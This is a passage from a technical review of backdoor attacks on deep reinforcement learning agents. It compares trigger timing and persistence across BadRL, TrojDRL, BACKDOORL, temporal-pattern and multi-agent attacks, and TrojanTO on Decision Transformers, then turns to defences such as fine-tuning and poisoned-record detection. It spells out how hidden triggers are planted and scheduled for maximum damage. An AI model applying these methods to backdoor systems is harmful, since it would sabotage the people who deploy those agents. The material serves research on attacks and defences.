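In the toy model with a failure threshold of 5, the episode ends after the seventh of the 20 consecutive bad actions, so the last 13 never happen. If the agent would have earned one point per timestep for 1,000 timesteps, it loses about 890 points when a persistent trigger starts at step 100, and about 90 when the same trigger starts at step 900. Once a trigger is long enough to cause failure, the loss depends on when it starts, and making it longer does not increase the loss.

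Under Hopper's default rules, a fall ends the episode, as does a collision in the lane-keeping task. An agent can also fail irreversibly without ending the episode, for example by dropping a ball it can't pick up again.

Which schedule does more harm depends on the threshold. Above 8.8, neither causes a failure, and between 1.01 and 8.8, only the persistent trigger does. Below 1, a single bad action causes a failure, so the schedule that triggers first does more damage. Regular single-frame triggers start near the beginning of the episode, while a persistent trigger with a random onset starts halfway through on average. This could partly explain why single-frame triggers did about as much harm as persistent ones in Wang and colleagues' unlearning attack, if one timestep of its trigger was enough to make a robot fall.

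In a real task, the threshold also changes from moment to moment. A hopping robot may tolerate a bad torque in mid-air but not as it lands, and a car can safely drift further on an empty road than beside a truck.

### BadRL's attack value

Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, put a number on how vulnerable a moment is. They define the attack value of a situation s as the expected return that the agent loses by taking the attacker's target action once:

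attack value(s) = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, target action)

Q* is the expected return from taking a given action and then playing perfectly. Suppose the target action in Breakout is to stay still. If the ball is far away, moving right might be worth 10 points and staying still 9.9, because the paddle can catch up later. The attack value is the difference, 0.1. If the ball is about to land just to the right of the paddle, moving right might be worth 10 and staying still 4, so the attack value is 6.

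The attacker doesn't know Q* but can estimate it by running a simulator of the task beforehand. At each timestep, BadRL then works as follows:

1. The attacker's own trained policy computes what a good agent would do. The attacker considers only situations where this is one particular action, such as moving right.
2. The attacker calculates the attack value and adds it to a list of the values from earlier situations of this kind.
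3. If the value is among the top k% on the list, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation.

The attacker uses this rule to choose both which training timesteps to poison and when to show the trigger to the trained agent. In training, the attacker also stops once the poisoning budget runs out. Early choices may be poor because the list is still short, and the first value always qualifies because there are no others to compare it with.

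The rule is hard for an attacker to apply at test time, because they have to know the agent's situation and calculate its attack value in time to use it. A trigger that appears at random or every 50 timesteps doesn't require this knowledge.

### From one bad action to many

The attack value also shows how the costs of several bad actions combine. Suppose an agent plays perfectly except when the trigger makes it take the target action. Each time that happens, the return it can expect falls by the attack value of its current situation. At other timesteps, its expected total doesn't change on average, because perfect play earns what the agent was already expected to earn. So, without discounting,

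expected loss of return = expected sum of the attack values at the triggered timesteps

The attack values in this sum are for the situations the agent actually reaches, including those its earlier bad actions created. In the toy model with squared costs, the first bad action has an attack value of 5.3, and the twentieth in a row has one of 87 because the robot is already far off course. When the bad actions are 50 timesteps apart, each has an attack value of about 5.3.

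Equal exposure means that the same number of losses are added up, but the size of each loss depends on what the agent was doing when the trigger appeared and how much it had recovered from the previous trigger.

An attacker who follows BadRL's rule can miss damage that takes several bad actions to build up. In the toy model with a failure threshold of 5, one bad action during normal movement does not reduce the return, so every ordinary moment has an attack value of 0. Seven consecutive bad actions end the episode, but the attack value becomes large only after the first six, so an attacker who waited for a high value would never start.

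### How BadRL compares with TrojDRL

Cui and colleagues tested BadRL on four Atari games, poisoning only 0.002% or 0.003% of the training timesteps. They also tested TrojDRL, with the trigger at consecutive timesteps as in its original tests. "Exposure" below is the share of observations that contained the trigger before the game ended. Unlike Gong and colleagues, they measure the drop from the score of a normally trained agent, not from the backdoored agent's own benign return:

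| Game | BadRL: exposure | BadRL: attack success | BadRL: drop | TrojDRL: exposure | TrojDRL: attack success | TrojDRL: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.69% | 100% | 100% | 12.47% | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.47% | 100% | 84.9% | 1.04% | 26.8% | 3.1% |
| Q*bert | 0.99% | 100% | 75.9% | 2.02% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 4.90% | 100% | 76.1% | 8.62% | 15.9% | 32.6% |

An attacker may need little exposure. In Breakout, BadRL removed most of the score with a trigger in about one of every 200 observations. In every game, it used 43% to 62% less exposure than TrojDRL and caused a larger drop in score.

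But only the Pong results are useful for judging the effect of timing, because TrojDRL's agents hardly learned the backdoor in the other three games. An agent that ignores the trigger three times out of four will lose little return under any schedule. Some of the small drops could also be due to chance. In Q*bert, the TrojDRL agent scored higher with the trigger (about 95% of the normal score) than without it (78%).

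In Pong, both backdoors worked almost every time, and BadRL did more damage with 38% of the exposure. This is some evidence that triggers at well-chosen moments can do more damage than a longer run of consecutive triggers. However, the two agents learned different triggers from different training data, and it is unclear how consecutive triggers came to cover only about an eighth of the observations. BadRL's triggers may also have come in short runs, because a paddle that is out of position in one frame will probably still be out of position in the next.

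The share of observations that contain a trigger is also an imperfect measure of the attacker's effort, because it depends on how long the game lasts. Five triggers are 0.5% of a 1,000-timestep game but 2.5% of a 200-timestep game. An attack that ends the game quickly can therefore appear to take more effort than a weaker attack with the same number of triggers.

BadRL's success comes partly from its trigger, whose pattern Cui and colleagues tune so that learning the backdoor and learning the game change the network in similar ways. They compared this with BadRL-CE, a variant that tunes the trigger to confuse the current policy. In Breakout, the variant's attack success was 0.4%, compared with 100% for BadRL, so choosing the right moments achieves nothing if the agent hasn't learned to respond to the trigger.

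In Pong and Q*bert, the variant also succeeded 100% of the time, which makes the two versions easier to compare:

| Game | BadRL: exposure | BadRL: drop | BadRL-CE: exposure | BadRL-CE: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.69% | 100% | 2.63% | 59.3% |
| Q*bert | 0.99% | 75.9% | 0.73% | 58.1% |

In both games, the drop is roughly proportional to exposure. The number of triggers still seems to matter when the attacker chooses their timing. However, two games are too few to establish a pattern, and the variant's Q*bert agent already scored 17% below normal without the trigger.

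### Harmful moments can be hard to teach

The backdoor may be hard to teach at moments when the target action does great harm, even though these are good moments to show the trigger. BadRL gives a false reward of +η for the target action and −η for any other, where η is the smallest positive reward in the game. As in the junction example, the agent prefers the target action only if the difference between these rewards, 2η, is greater than the future reward it would give up. That future reward is largest when the attack value is high.

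This may explain why BadRL almost never succeeded on Highway Merge in Rathbun and colleagues' *SleeperNets* tests, while TrojDRL succeeded more than half the time. A fixed reward is least likely to sway the agent at the timesteps where a merge would do the most harm. The tests also used hand-made triggers, which removed the advantage BadRL gets from tuning its own.

A SleeperNets reward should avoid the problem because it cancels future rewards. BadRL uses one rule to choose both training and test timesteps, but an attacker could also choose training timesteps where the agent learns the backdoor best and test timesteps where the attack does the most damage.

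### Choosing timesteps in training

SpecDRL, presented at ICML in 2026, selects timesteps for their influence on training. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that describes it, ranks them by two quantities. Return-to-go is the reward the agent collects from timestep t to the end of the episode. The temporal-difference error is the gap between what the critic predicted and what the next timestep suggests:

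error = reward + γV(next observation) − V(current observation)

If the critic predicted 5 points, the agent received 1, and the next situation is worth 7, the error with γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 × 7 − 5 = 2.93. A large error changes the network a lot, so poisoning a timestep with a large error should affect what the agent learns more than poisoning one where the prediction was accurate.

Neither quantity is an attack value. A timestep can have a high return-to-go even if the target action would do no harm, as when a car on an open road briefly releases the accelerator. SpecDRL reached nearly 100% attack success in 12 Atari environments, and the agents learned the backdoor faster while keeping their normal performance. These results show how well the agents learned the backdoor, but they don't measure how much return a given schedule of triggers removes. SpecDRL also changes the trigger and the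 rewards, so its overall success doesn't show how much the choice of timesteps contributed.

"Timing" has other meanings in this literature. Li and colleagues use "injection timing" for the point in training at which poisoning begins. Cui and colleagues describe Gong and colleagues as manipulating rewards over consecutive timesteps, but Gong and colleagues poison randomly chosen records and use consecutive triggers only in testing.

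Attacks with the same name can also have different schedules. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that manage mobile networks, tests a version of SleeperNets that triggers an unbroken segment of an episode, whereas the original picks timesteps at random. Its version of TrojDRL triggers every timestep in half of the episodes, and its version of BadRL triggers only timesteps where the gap in Q exceeds a threshold. The three also use different rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

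### Earlier attacks on ordinary agents

Before BadRL, researchers studied when to attack using adversarial perturbations instead of backdoors. A perturbation is a small change to the observation, calculated to make an untampered agent choose a wrong action. These experiments show how the timing of a wrong action affects the score, but they don't show how a backdoored agent would respond to a trigger, because the agents tested had no hidden behaviour to activate.

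Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the strategically timed attack. An attacker who can perturb any combination of timesteps in an episode of length L has 2ᴸ combinations to choose from, far too many to test. Lin and colleagues instead attack whenever the agent strongly prefers one action over another:

preference(s) = probability of the most likely action − probability of the least likely action

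The attacker sets a threshold and perturbs the observation only when the agent's preference reaches it. The attacker designs the perturbation to make the agent take its least preferred action. In one Pong game, the agent had no strong preference at step 25, when the ball was far from its paddle, and a perturbation there did not affect the score. At step 84, it strongly preferred to move up. A perturbation made it move down instead, and it missed the ball.

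Across five Atari games and two training algorithms, perturbing an average of 25% of the timesteps lowered the score as much as perturbing all of them. Even 25% is far more than the 0.5% to 5% exposure in BadRL's tests.

Preference is easier to calculate than an attack value because it needs only the agent's action probabilities. But it measures how sure the agent is, not how much damage a wrong action would do. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side. The agent might give left and right a probability of 0.5 each and straight ahead a probability of 0. The preference is only 0.5, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.8 would not attack, even though driving straight ahead would cause a crash and so have a very high attack value.

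Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, came closer to a comparison at equal exposure. They attacked a Pong agent in four ways:

- perturbing every frame, which was very effective
- perturbing every tenth frame, which was much less effective
- calculating a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in the nine frames between, which was as effective as calculating a new one for every frame
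- perturbing only frames where the agent's estimated future reward was above 1.4, which was also very effective

The attacker who used the estimated reward perturbed about 120 frames per episode, compared with about 125 for the one who perturbed every tenth frame. The first attacker's much greater effect must therefore come from the choice of frames. Kos and Song's explanation is that frames with a high estimate matter more because the agent is close to scoring.

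Perturbing consecutive frames may also have contributed. The estimate probably stays above 1.4 for several frames as the ball approaches, so many of the 120 perturbations may have been consecutive, while those at every tenth frame never were. If so, the experiment changed both the timing and the continuity of the attack, and their effects can't be separated.

Later attacks on ordinary agents needed even fewer timesteps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a "critical point" attack that needs only one or two, but requires knowledge of the particular task. A second version replaces this knowledge with a trained adversary, which decides at each timestep whether to attack and which wrong action to cause. Such an adversary could in principle learn to start a sequence of bad actions that does damage only at the end, which a rule based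 on single-step attack values would miss.

### Equal exposure is not equal opportunity

Suppose an episode of 1,000 timesteps contains one critical period of 10 timesteps, during which any bad action ends the episode. Bad actions at other times do no lasting harm. If the attacker doesn't know when the critical period will come, 20 single-frame triggers spaced 50 timesteps apart have a 20% chance (10 in 50) of hitting it. A persistent trigger that lasts 20 timesteps and starts at random has only about a 3% chance. An attacker who can recognise the critical period needs only one single-frame trigger.

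Now suppose the agent fails only if it takes seven bad actions in a row, but these can come at any time. The persistent trigger then always makes the agent fail, while the 20 single-frame triggers never do. The better schedule differs between the two examples, even though the exposure is the same.

A few well-timed single-frame triggers may therefore do more harm than a badly timed persistent trigger, even one with much more exposure. None of these studies tests this directly on a backdoored agent. Gong and colleagues compare single-frame triggers at regular intervals with a persistent trigger that starts at random, so neither schedule depends on what the agent is doing. Cui and colleagues choose when to show the trigger, but the attacks they compare also differ in trigger, training and exposure. Kos and Song keep exposure nearly equal, but their agent has no backdoor.

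A direct test would use one backdoored agent and a fixed number of triggered timesteps to compare single-frame and persistent triggers, first at random moments and then at moments with high attack values. It would also need to record when each trigger started and when the agent failed, because an earlier start leaves more return to lose. The results might differ for a recurrent policy, which can keep misbehaving after a single triggered frame.

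## Backdoors whose effect outlasts the trigger

Gong and colleagues tested agents without memory, so each triggered timestep could cause only one bad action. A recurrent policy has memory, so it can keep choosing bad actions for several timesteps after the trigger disappears, or for the rest of the episode. A brief trigger may then do as much harm as a long one, and many brief triggers may do more.

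### Memory in the policy and memory in the environment

A memoryless policy behaves normally again as soon as the trigger is gone from its observation, so harm can continue only through the state it left the environment in. For example, a car that left its route while the trigger was present is still on the wrong road afterward.

The environment can also keep the backdoor itself active. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defences, defines a backdoored policy as one that tries to win in normal situations and to fail in triggered ones. Such a policy needs no memory if the agent can always tell from its current observation which kind of situation it is in. Suppose a trigger makes a delivery robot turn into a side corridor, and the attacker has trained the robot to stop whenever it observes that corridor. The robot will stay there after the trigger has gone. In many tasks, though, later observations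 don't show that a trigger has appeared, so the agent has to remember it.

Several of the attacks below use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network designed to hold information for many timesteps. Each of its memory cells stores a number c, which it updates at every timestep:

new c = f × old c + i × new information

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes both from the current observation and its own previous output. Suppose the trigger opens the input gate and writes a 1 into an empty cell. If f then stays at 1 and i at 0, the cell holds the 1 until the episode ends. If f is 0.99 instead, 37% of it remains after 100 timesteps, and if f is 0.9, 12% remains after 20.

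### One frame that changes the goal

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, trained an LSTM agent to cross a grid with holes. The agent starts at the bottom and observes only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. The user wants it to go to the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to go to the top left. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in the agent's view for only one timestep.

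During training, some episodes are normal and reward the agent for reaching the user's corner. In the others, the patch appears at a random timestep, and from then on only the attacker's corner earns a reward. The agent receives +1 for reaching the correct corner and −1 for falling into a hole or going to the wrong corner. The probability that an episode contains the trigger is

0.5 − (performance with trigger − performance without trigger)

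If the agent scores 0.9 with the trigger and 0.7 without it, this probability is 0.3, so the agent gets more practice at its weaker task.

Yang and colleagues trained a clean agent and a backdoored agent on 17 × 17 grids with 30 holes, then tested them 1,000 times on each of several other layouts. These are some of the results, where success with the trigger means reaching the attacker's corner:

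| Grid | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11, 22 holes | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15 × 15, 15 holes | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19, 38 holes | 95.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

On the four largest grids, one triggered timestep sent the agent to the attacker's corner at least 92% of the time. The user then loses the whole reward for the episode, with an exposure of 1. A memoryless agent would have taken at most one wrong step before turning back towards the user's corner.

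To find where the agent stored the trigger, Yang and colleagues recorded its memory cells over 350 runs with the trigger and 350 without. Some cells didn't react to the trigger, and others reacted briefly. A few changed and stayed changed, which never happened in the clean agent. When the researchers altered these cells by hand, the agent switched to the other corner but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that the cells store the goal rather than the skill of navigating.

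The same cells can also switch by accident. On the empty 23 × 23 grid, they changed between about timestep 23 and timestep 30, although no trigger had appeared, and the agent went to the attacker's corner. Every trial on an empty grid is the same, so the 0% is one mistake repeated 1,000 times. Still, accidental activation is a bigger problem for the attacker when the effect lasts. It makes a memoryless agent take one bad action, but here it spoils the episode and could lead the user to discover the backdoor.

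Yang and colleagues suggest adding an "off" trigger, which returns the agent to normal, and a delay between the trigger and the change in behaviour. The delay would make it harder for an investigator to work out what caused the failure.

### An opponent that stands still

In the grid world, the attacker needs to control what the agent observes. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studies two-player games, where the attacker can instead activate the backdoor by playing as the opponent. The trigger is standing still for a few timesteps, which looks harmless but is rare in normal play.

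The experiments used four games between simulated robots. In the two Run to Goal games, one with four-legged "ants" and one with humanoids, two robots race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a humanoid wins if it is still standing after its opponent falls, but a fall before the two have touched counts as a tie.

The attacker first trains a policy to lose quickly, because an LSTM's memory fades and the victim may forget the trigger before it has lost. A victim that simply stopped moving could take a long time to lose. In the ant race, it would even block the opponent's way. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the fast-failing policy to maximise

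Σ γᵗ (c − rₜ)

where rₜ is the ordinary reward and c is a negative constant. Subtracting rₜ makes the agent try to lose, and c penalises every extra timestep it takes.

Next, the attacker writes a program that follows a normal policy until the opponent stands still and the fast-failing policy afterwards. Anyone who inspected this program would notice the switch, so the attacker records its games and trains an LSTM to imitate them. The recordings don't include the variable that tracks whether the trigger has appeared, so the LSTM has to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements and remember it.

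The table compares how many timesteps the fast-failing policy and an inactive robot took to lose, and gives the finished victim's results over 1,000 games:

| Game | Timesteps to lose: fast-failing | Timesteps to lose: inactive | Victim's wins, no trigger | Victim's wins, trigger | Ties, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 223 | 266 | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 54 | 110 | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
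| You Shall Not Pass | 63 | 72 | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Sumo | 40 | 61 | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The trigger reduced the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the humanoid race, it also reduced the victim's rate of losing, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most games became ties. Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raised the rate of losing by 4 to 33 points, which is wrong for this race.

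The experiments didn't test how a clean victim plays against an opponent that stands still. A clean victim might win more often because the opponent is wasting time, or less often because it has never met this behaviour. The true effect of the backdoor could therefore be larger or smaller than these figures.

The best starting time depended on the game's rules. In three of the games, the opponent stood still at the start. In Sumo, the attack worked best when the opponent waited about 60 timesteps, because an early fall would only have produced a tie.

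### How long the opponent has to stand still

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the trigger. These are the victim's win rates over 1,000 games at each length:

| Trigger length | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.9% | 11.2% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 14.9% | 19.9% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% |
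| 100 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 8.7% |

In You Shall Not Pass and the humanoid race, the victim's win rate reaches zero at a trigger length of 30. In the ant race, it levels off between 30 and 50, where the difference could be due to chance, but falls again at 100. In Sumo, the victim's wins level off at a length of 10, but its losses rise from 4.5% of games at that length to 32.1% at 30 and 36.8% at 100, as ties become less common.

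If the agent recognised the trigger immediately and never forgot it, five timesteps would do as much harm as 100. A longer trigger may do more harm because the agent is more likely to recognise it, or because the agent's memory of it has less time to fade before the game ends. The time the victim needs to lose gives some support to the second explanation. A 30-timestep trigger covers between 48% and 75% of that time in the three humanoid games, but only 13% in the ant race, where a 100-timestep trigger covers 45%. In all four games, the trigger does most of its damage once it lasts for about half the time the victim needs to lose.

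This comparison is rough because the times come from the fast-failing policy playing a normal opponent. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether they trained a new victim for each trigger length. If they did, the table compares different backdoors as well as different lengths. They suggest a trigger could be as short as one timestep, but the shortest they tested was five, and they didn't test a series of brief triggers.

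### Triggers spread over several observations

An agent may also need memory to detect the trigger itself. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used triggers spread over a sequence of observations, so no single observation contains the whole trigger.

The victim is an LSTM agent that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud service. Each job is one timestep, and the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 that is higher when the job finishes sooner. The attacker is a customer who submits a particular sequence of jobs. For one of the four triggers, four successive values have to meet these conditions:

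- d₁ − d₀ is between −3 and −2.6
- d₂ − d₁ is between 90 and 100
- d₃ − d₂ is between −25 and −12
- d₃ − d₀ is between 70 and 79

The values are apparently job lengths, which average 200 with a standard deviation of 20. The sequence 158, 155.2, 248, 230 would activate the backdoor. Each length is within 2.4 standard deviations of the average, so none is very unusual, but they rarely occur in this order by chance.

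When the last job in the pattern arrives, the training program starts a countdown and replaces the reward r with 1 − r until the countdown ends. The agent learns to choose bad machines during the countdown and good ones afterwards. The four triggers span 4, 4, 5 and 6 jobs, and their effects are designed to last 7, 4, 6 and 3 jobs, respectively. Yu and colleagues limited the duration because an agent that never returned to normal would be easier to notice.

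To check whether the bad behaviour stops on time, they defined the attack persistence rate:

persistence rate = 1 − |designed duration − actual duration| / designed duration

If the bad behaviour is designed to last 7 timesteps but lasts 6 or 8, the rate is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, so the measure penalises stopping late as much as stopping early.

Across the four triggers and five workloads, the rate ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 and averaged 0.98. In three of these 20 cases, it was higher than the attack success rate. That would be impossible if failed activations counted as a duration of zero, so the rate probably describes only the attacks that worked. It also doesn't measure how much reward the agent lost.

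After each attack, rewards and response times quickly returned to normal. But when two attacks came close together, the second tended to cause longer delays, because the scheduler hadn't yet cleared the queue of jobs left by the first. The effect persisted in the environment even though the policy behaved normally between the attacks. The same kind of accumulation can make consecutive bad actions worse for a robot. However, the evidence is a plot of a few attacks, and Yu and colleagues give no averages for attacks separated by different lengths of time.

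They limited the designed durations to 10 timesteps because they expected the LSTM to have trouble remembering for longer. In a further test, they extended one effect to 42 timesteps, and it did more harm. They don't report the persistence rate for that test, so it is unclear whether the agent remembered for all 42.

### One backdoored member of a team

*A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) extended this idea to the video game StarCraft. Eight marines, each controlled by its own recurrent policy, fight eight enemy marines. The attacker backdoors one member of the team and controls an enemy unit.

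The enemy unit triggers the backdoor by moving back and forth for five timesteps. Its horizontal distance from the backdoored marine alternates between about 8.9 and 6.2, while its vertical position stays within 0.1 of the marine's. The marine then behaves badly for 20 timesteps.

A marine that played badly by itself might do little harm to a team of eight. During the 20 timesteps, the attacker therefore trains it with a mixture of two rewards:

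reward = (1 − λ) × reversed team reward + λ × influence on teammates

The reversed reward is high when the team does badly. To measure influence, the training program runs the next timestep twice from the same situation, once with a clean marine's action and once with the backdoored marine's, and counts how many teammates respond differently. It then scales this count to the same range as the reversed reward.

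Yu and colleagues tested the attack on teams trained with two standard algorithms, VDN and QMIX. They define the attack success rate as the relative fall in the team's win rate compared with a clean team. With λ = 0.5, they report success rates of 91.6% for VDN and 90.7% for QMIX. These correspond to win rates of about 8% and 9% with the trigger, compared with about 92% and 93% for the same backdoored teams without it. When the marine trained only on the reversed reward, the success rates were 79.1% and 69.0%. When it trained only on influence, they were 13.2% and 11.2%, so distracting teammates isn't enough unless it also helps to lose the game.

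In one game that Yu and colleagues describe, the backdoored marine left the battle but stayed where its teammates could see it. Two of them moved out of position, the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, and all eight marines died. The bad behaviour lasted 20 timesteps, from 11 to 30, which was effectively the rest of the game, since a comparable game without the trigger was over by timestep 31. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a team could recover after a shorter effect, and any marines that died during it couldn't return.

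### When the memory is short

The attack on world models by Huang and colleagues allows a direct comparison of agents that remember more and less. They measured how far the agent's action was from the attacker's target while the magenta sphere was visible, and for an equally long period after it disappeared. A value of 0 means an exact match, and an untampered agent scores between 0.88 and 0.96 on these two movement tasks:

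| Agent | Error while the sphere is visible | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| R2-Dreamer (recurrent) | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| TD-MPC2 (recent observations only) | 0.217 | 0.866 |

The recurrent agents kept choosing almost the same bad action, while TD-MPC2 returned to its normal behavior. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the attack trained the recurrent agents to continue for eight timesteps after the sphere disappeared and TD-MPC2 for only two.

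In Finger Spin, DreamerV3 kept taking the target action for the remaining third of the episode, much longer than the eight timesteps the attack trained for. In two robot-arm tasks, it gradually drifted away from the target action. The long effect may occur because the agent's memory also includes its own past actions, so each bad action may help prolong the behaviour.

Other agents have a memory that covers only a fixed number of recent timesteps. A trajectory-optimisation model, such as Decision Transformer, treats control as sequence prediction. It predicts the next action from the observations and actions of roughly the last 20 timesteps and the return it should still collect. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in such models after their normal training, using only ten recorded episodes.

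The method makes two copies of each batch of training data. One copy is left unchanged to preserve normal behaviour. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger to one observation and trains the model to respond with the target action. The method alternates between adjusting the trigger's values and adjusting the model, then freezes the trigger halfway through. False rewards made no difference, because these models learn by imitating recorded actions.

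In one version of the attack, a single triggered observation makes the model repeat the target action for the next 5, 10 or 15 timesteps. These are the combined scores for attack success and normal performance:

| Further timesteps of the target action | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

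A longer effect adds little difficulty for the attacker. On Walker2D, the score is lower for 5 timesteps than for 15, so duration doesn't seem to be the main difficulty within this range. However, the target action was maximum torque at every joint, which is easy to teach. Across all the targets, tasks and models that Dai and colleagues tested with the ordinary version, the attack success rate averaged 71.9%.

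Dai and colleagues put the maximum effect duration at less than 20 timesteps, because the backdoor switches off once the trigger leaves the model's window. The model's memory ends abruptly instead of fading as an LSTM's does. An attacker might get around the limit by training the model to treat its own recent bad actions, which are also in the window, as a new trigger. Dai and colleagues didn't try this.

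### When brief triggers should do more harm

For memoryless agents, Gong and colleagues found that a persistent trigger did more harm than single-frame triggers with the same exposure. A lasting effect could reverse this result. Suppose each triggered timestep starts m bad timesteps, including itself, and that a new trigger restarts the count. If n single-frame triggers are at least m timesteps apart, then

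bad timesteps from single frames = n × m

bad timesteps from one unbroken run = n + m − 1

In an unbroken run, most triggers arrive when the agent is already misbehaving, so they extend the effect by only one timestep each. These are the totals for 20 triggered timesteps in an episode of 1,000:

| Bad timesteps started by each trigger | 20 single frames, 50 timesteps apart | One run of 20 |
|---|---|---|
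| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 23 |
| 10 | 200 | 29 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 69 |

When the effect lasts 10 timesteps, single-frame triggers cause almost seven times as many bad timesteps. The advantage shrinks again when the effect is very long. If one trigger spoils the rest of the episode, as in Yang and colleagues' grid world, the other 19 add nothing, and only the timing of the first matters.

Fewer bad timesteps can cause a larger loss of return when they are consecutive, because the errors can build up. In the toy model of a robot's deviation, with squared penalties, the unbroken run does more harm when each trigger starts three bad timesteps or fewer, and the single frames do more harm when each starts four or more. With 10, the total penalty is about 7,800 for the single frames and about 2,000 for the unbroken run. If seven bad actions in a row make the robot fall, one single-frame trigger with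 an effect duration of 10 is enough to end the episode.

The calculation also assumes that a single frame always activates the backdoor. If single frames sometimes fail but an unbroken run always succeeds, the single frames still cause more bad timesteps as long as each works more than 14.5% of the time (29 / 200). A trigger like standing still may not reach that rate, because the agent has to observe it for a while before recognising it.

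Sequential triggers have a further disadvantage, because the attacker must show several timesteps to activate the backdoor once:

| Attack | Timesteps needed to show the trigger once | Bad timesteps started | Bad timesteps per triggered timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, job scheduling | 4 to 6 | 3 to 7 | 0.5 to 1.75 |
| Yu and colleagues, StarCraft | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Dai and colleagues, repeated action | 1 | 6 to 16 | 6 to 16 |

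The job-scheduling trigger that spans six jobs causes only three bad decisions. For the same exposure, it causes fewer bad timesteps than an ordinary trigger in a memoryless agent, although it may be much harder to notice.

None of these attacks tests the predicted reversal. The nearest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who tried Gong and colleagues' six schedules on the version of TrojanTO that doesn't prolong the target action. The model's normalised return was 0.866 without the trigger, 0.398 with single frames at an interval of 50, and 0.018 with a persistent trigger of length 20. The persistent trigger did more harm, as one would expect without a lasting effect. Its near-zero return also suggests that it appeared near the start of the episode, which would have made it more harmful. With the version that repeats the action for 15 further timesteps, the 20 single frames should cause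 320 bad timesteps, and the persistent trigger 35.

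## Detecting and removing backdoors

A developer can try to remove a backdoor before using an agent, or monitor the agent while it runs and override its bad actions. In published tests, some defences of each kind recover most of the lost return. But most of those tests use a single trigger schedule, and a defence that works against one schedule may fail against another. A monitor also prevents more of the loss if it responds quickly. On Half-Cheetah, one that restored normal control within five timesteps would prevent most of the loss from a 20-timestep trigger. Three papers from 2026 propose ways to intervene while an agent runs, but none measures how many timesteps its method takes to respond.

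### Further training on clean data

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the trained agent on data that never contain the trigger. These data don't correct the agent's response to the trigger, so the backdoor weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights that the backdoor depends on.

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the agents they had backdoored with BAFFLE. Average performance under the trigger rose by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on Half-Cheetah and 1.2% in lane keeping, and fell by 0.9% on Walker2D. The trigger appeared as single frames at an interval of 20. Before fine-tuning, this schedule had lowered the average Half-Cheetah agent's return by 913 points. If the 8.1% is a relative rise in normalised return, fine-tuning recovered about 270 of those points. The test doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work against the persistent trigger of length 20, which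 lowered the same agents' return by 2,241 points.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the victims of BACKDOORL, their attack on two-player games. The victim's win rate under the trigger rose by 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points in three games and fell by 4.9 points in the fourth. Fine-tuning left much of the damage in place, since the trigger had lowered win rates by 17 to 37 points.

Yu and colleagues had mixed results when they retrained backdoored agents with PPO. In Space Invaders, the score under the trigger rose from 114 to 752, slightly more than the 722 that the backdoored agent scored without a trigger. In Pong, it rose only from 2.1 to 3.0, and the score without a trigger fell from 16.9 to 7.1.

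### Searching the dataset for poisoned records

A developer who has the training data can look for the poisoned records themselves. Two standard methods come from image classification, and both examine a trained network's internal response to each record. Activation clustering divides the responses into two groups and treats an unusually small or distinct group as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the responses vary most and gives each record the score

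score = [v · (response − average response)]²

Poisoned records should have high scores if the trigger shifts all their responses the same way.

Gong and colleagues tried both methods on BAFFLE and measured the results with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

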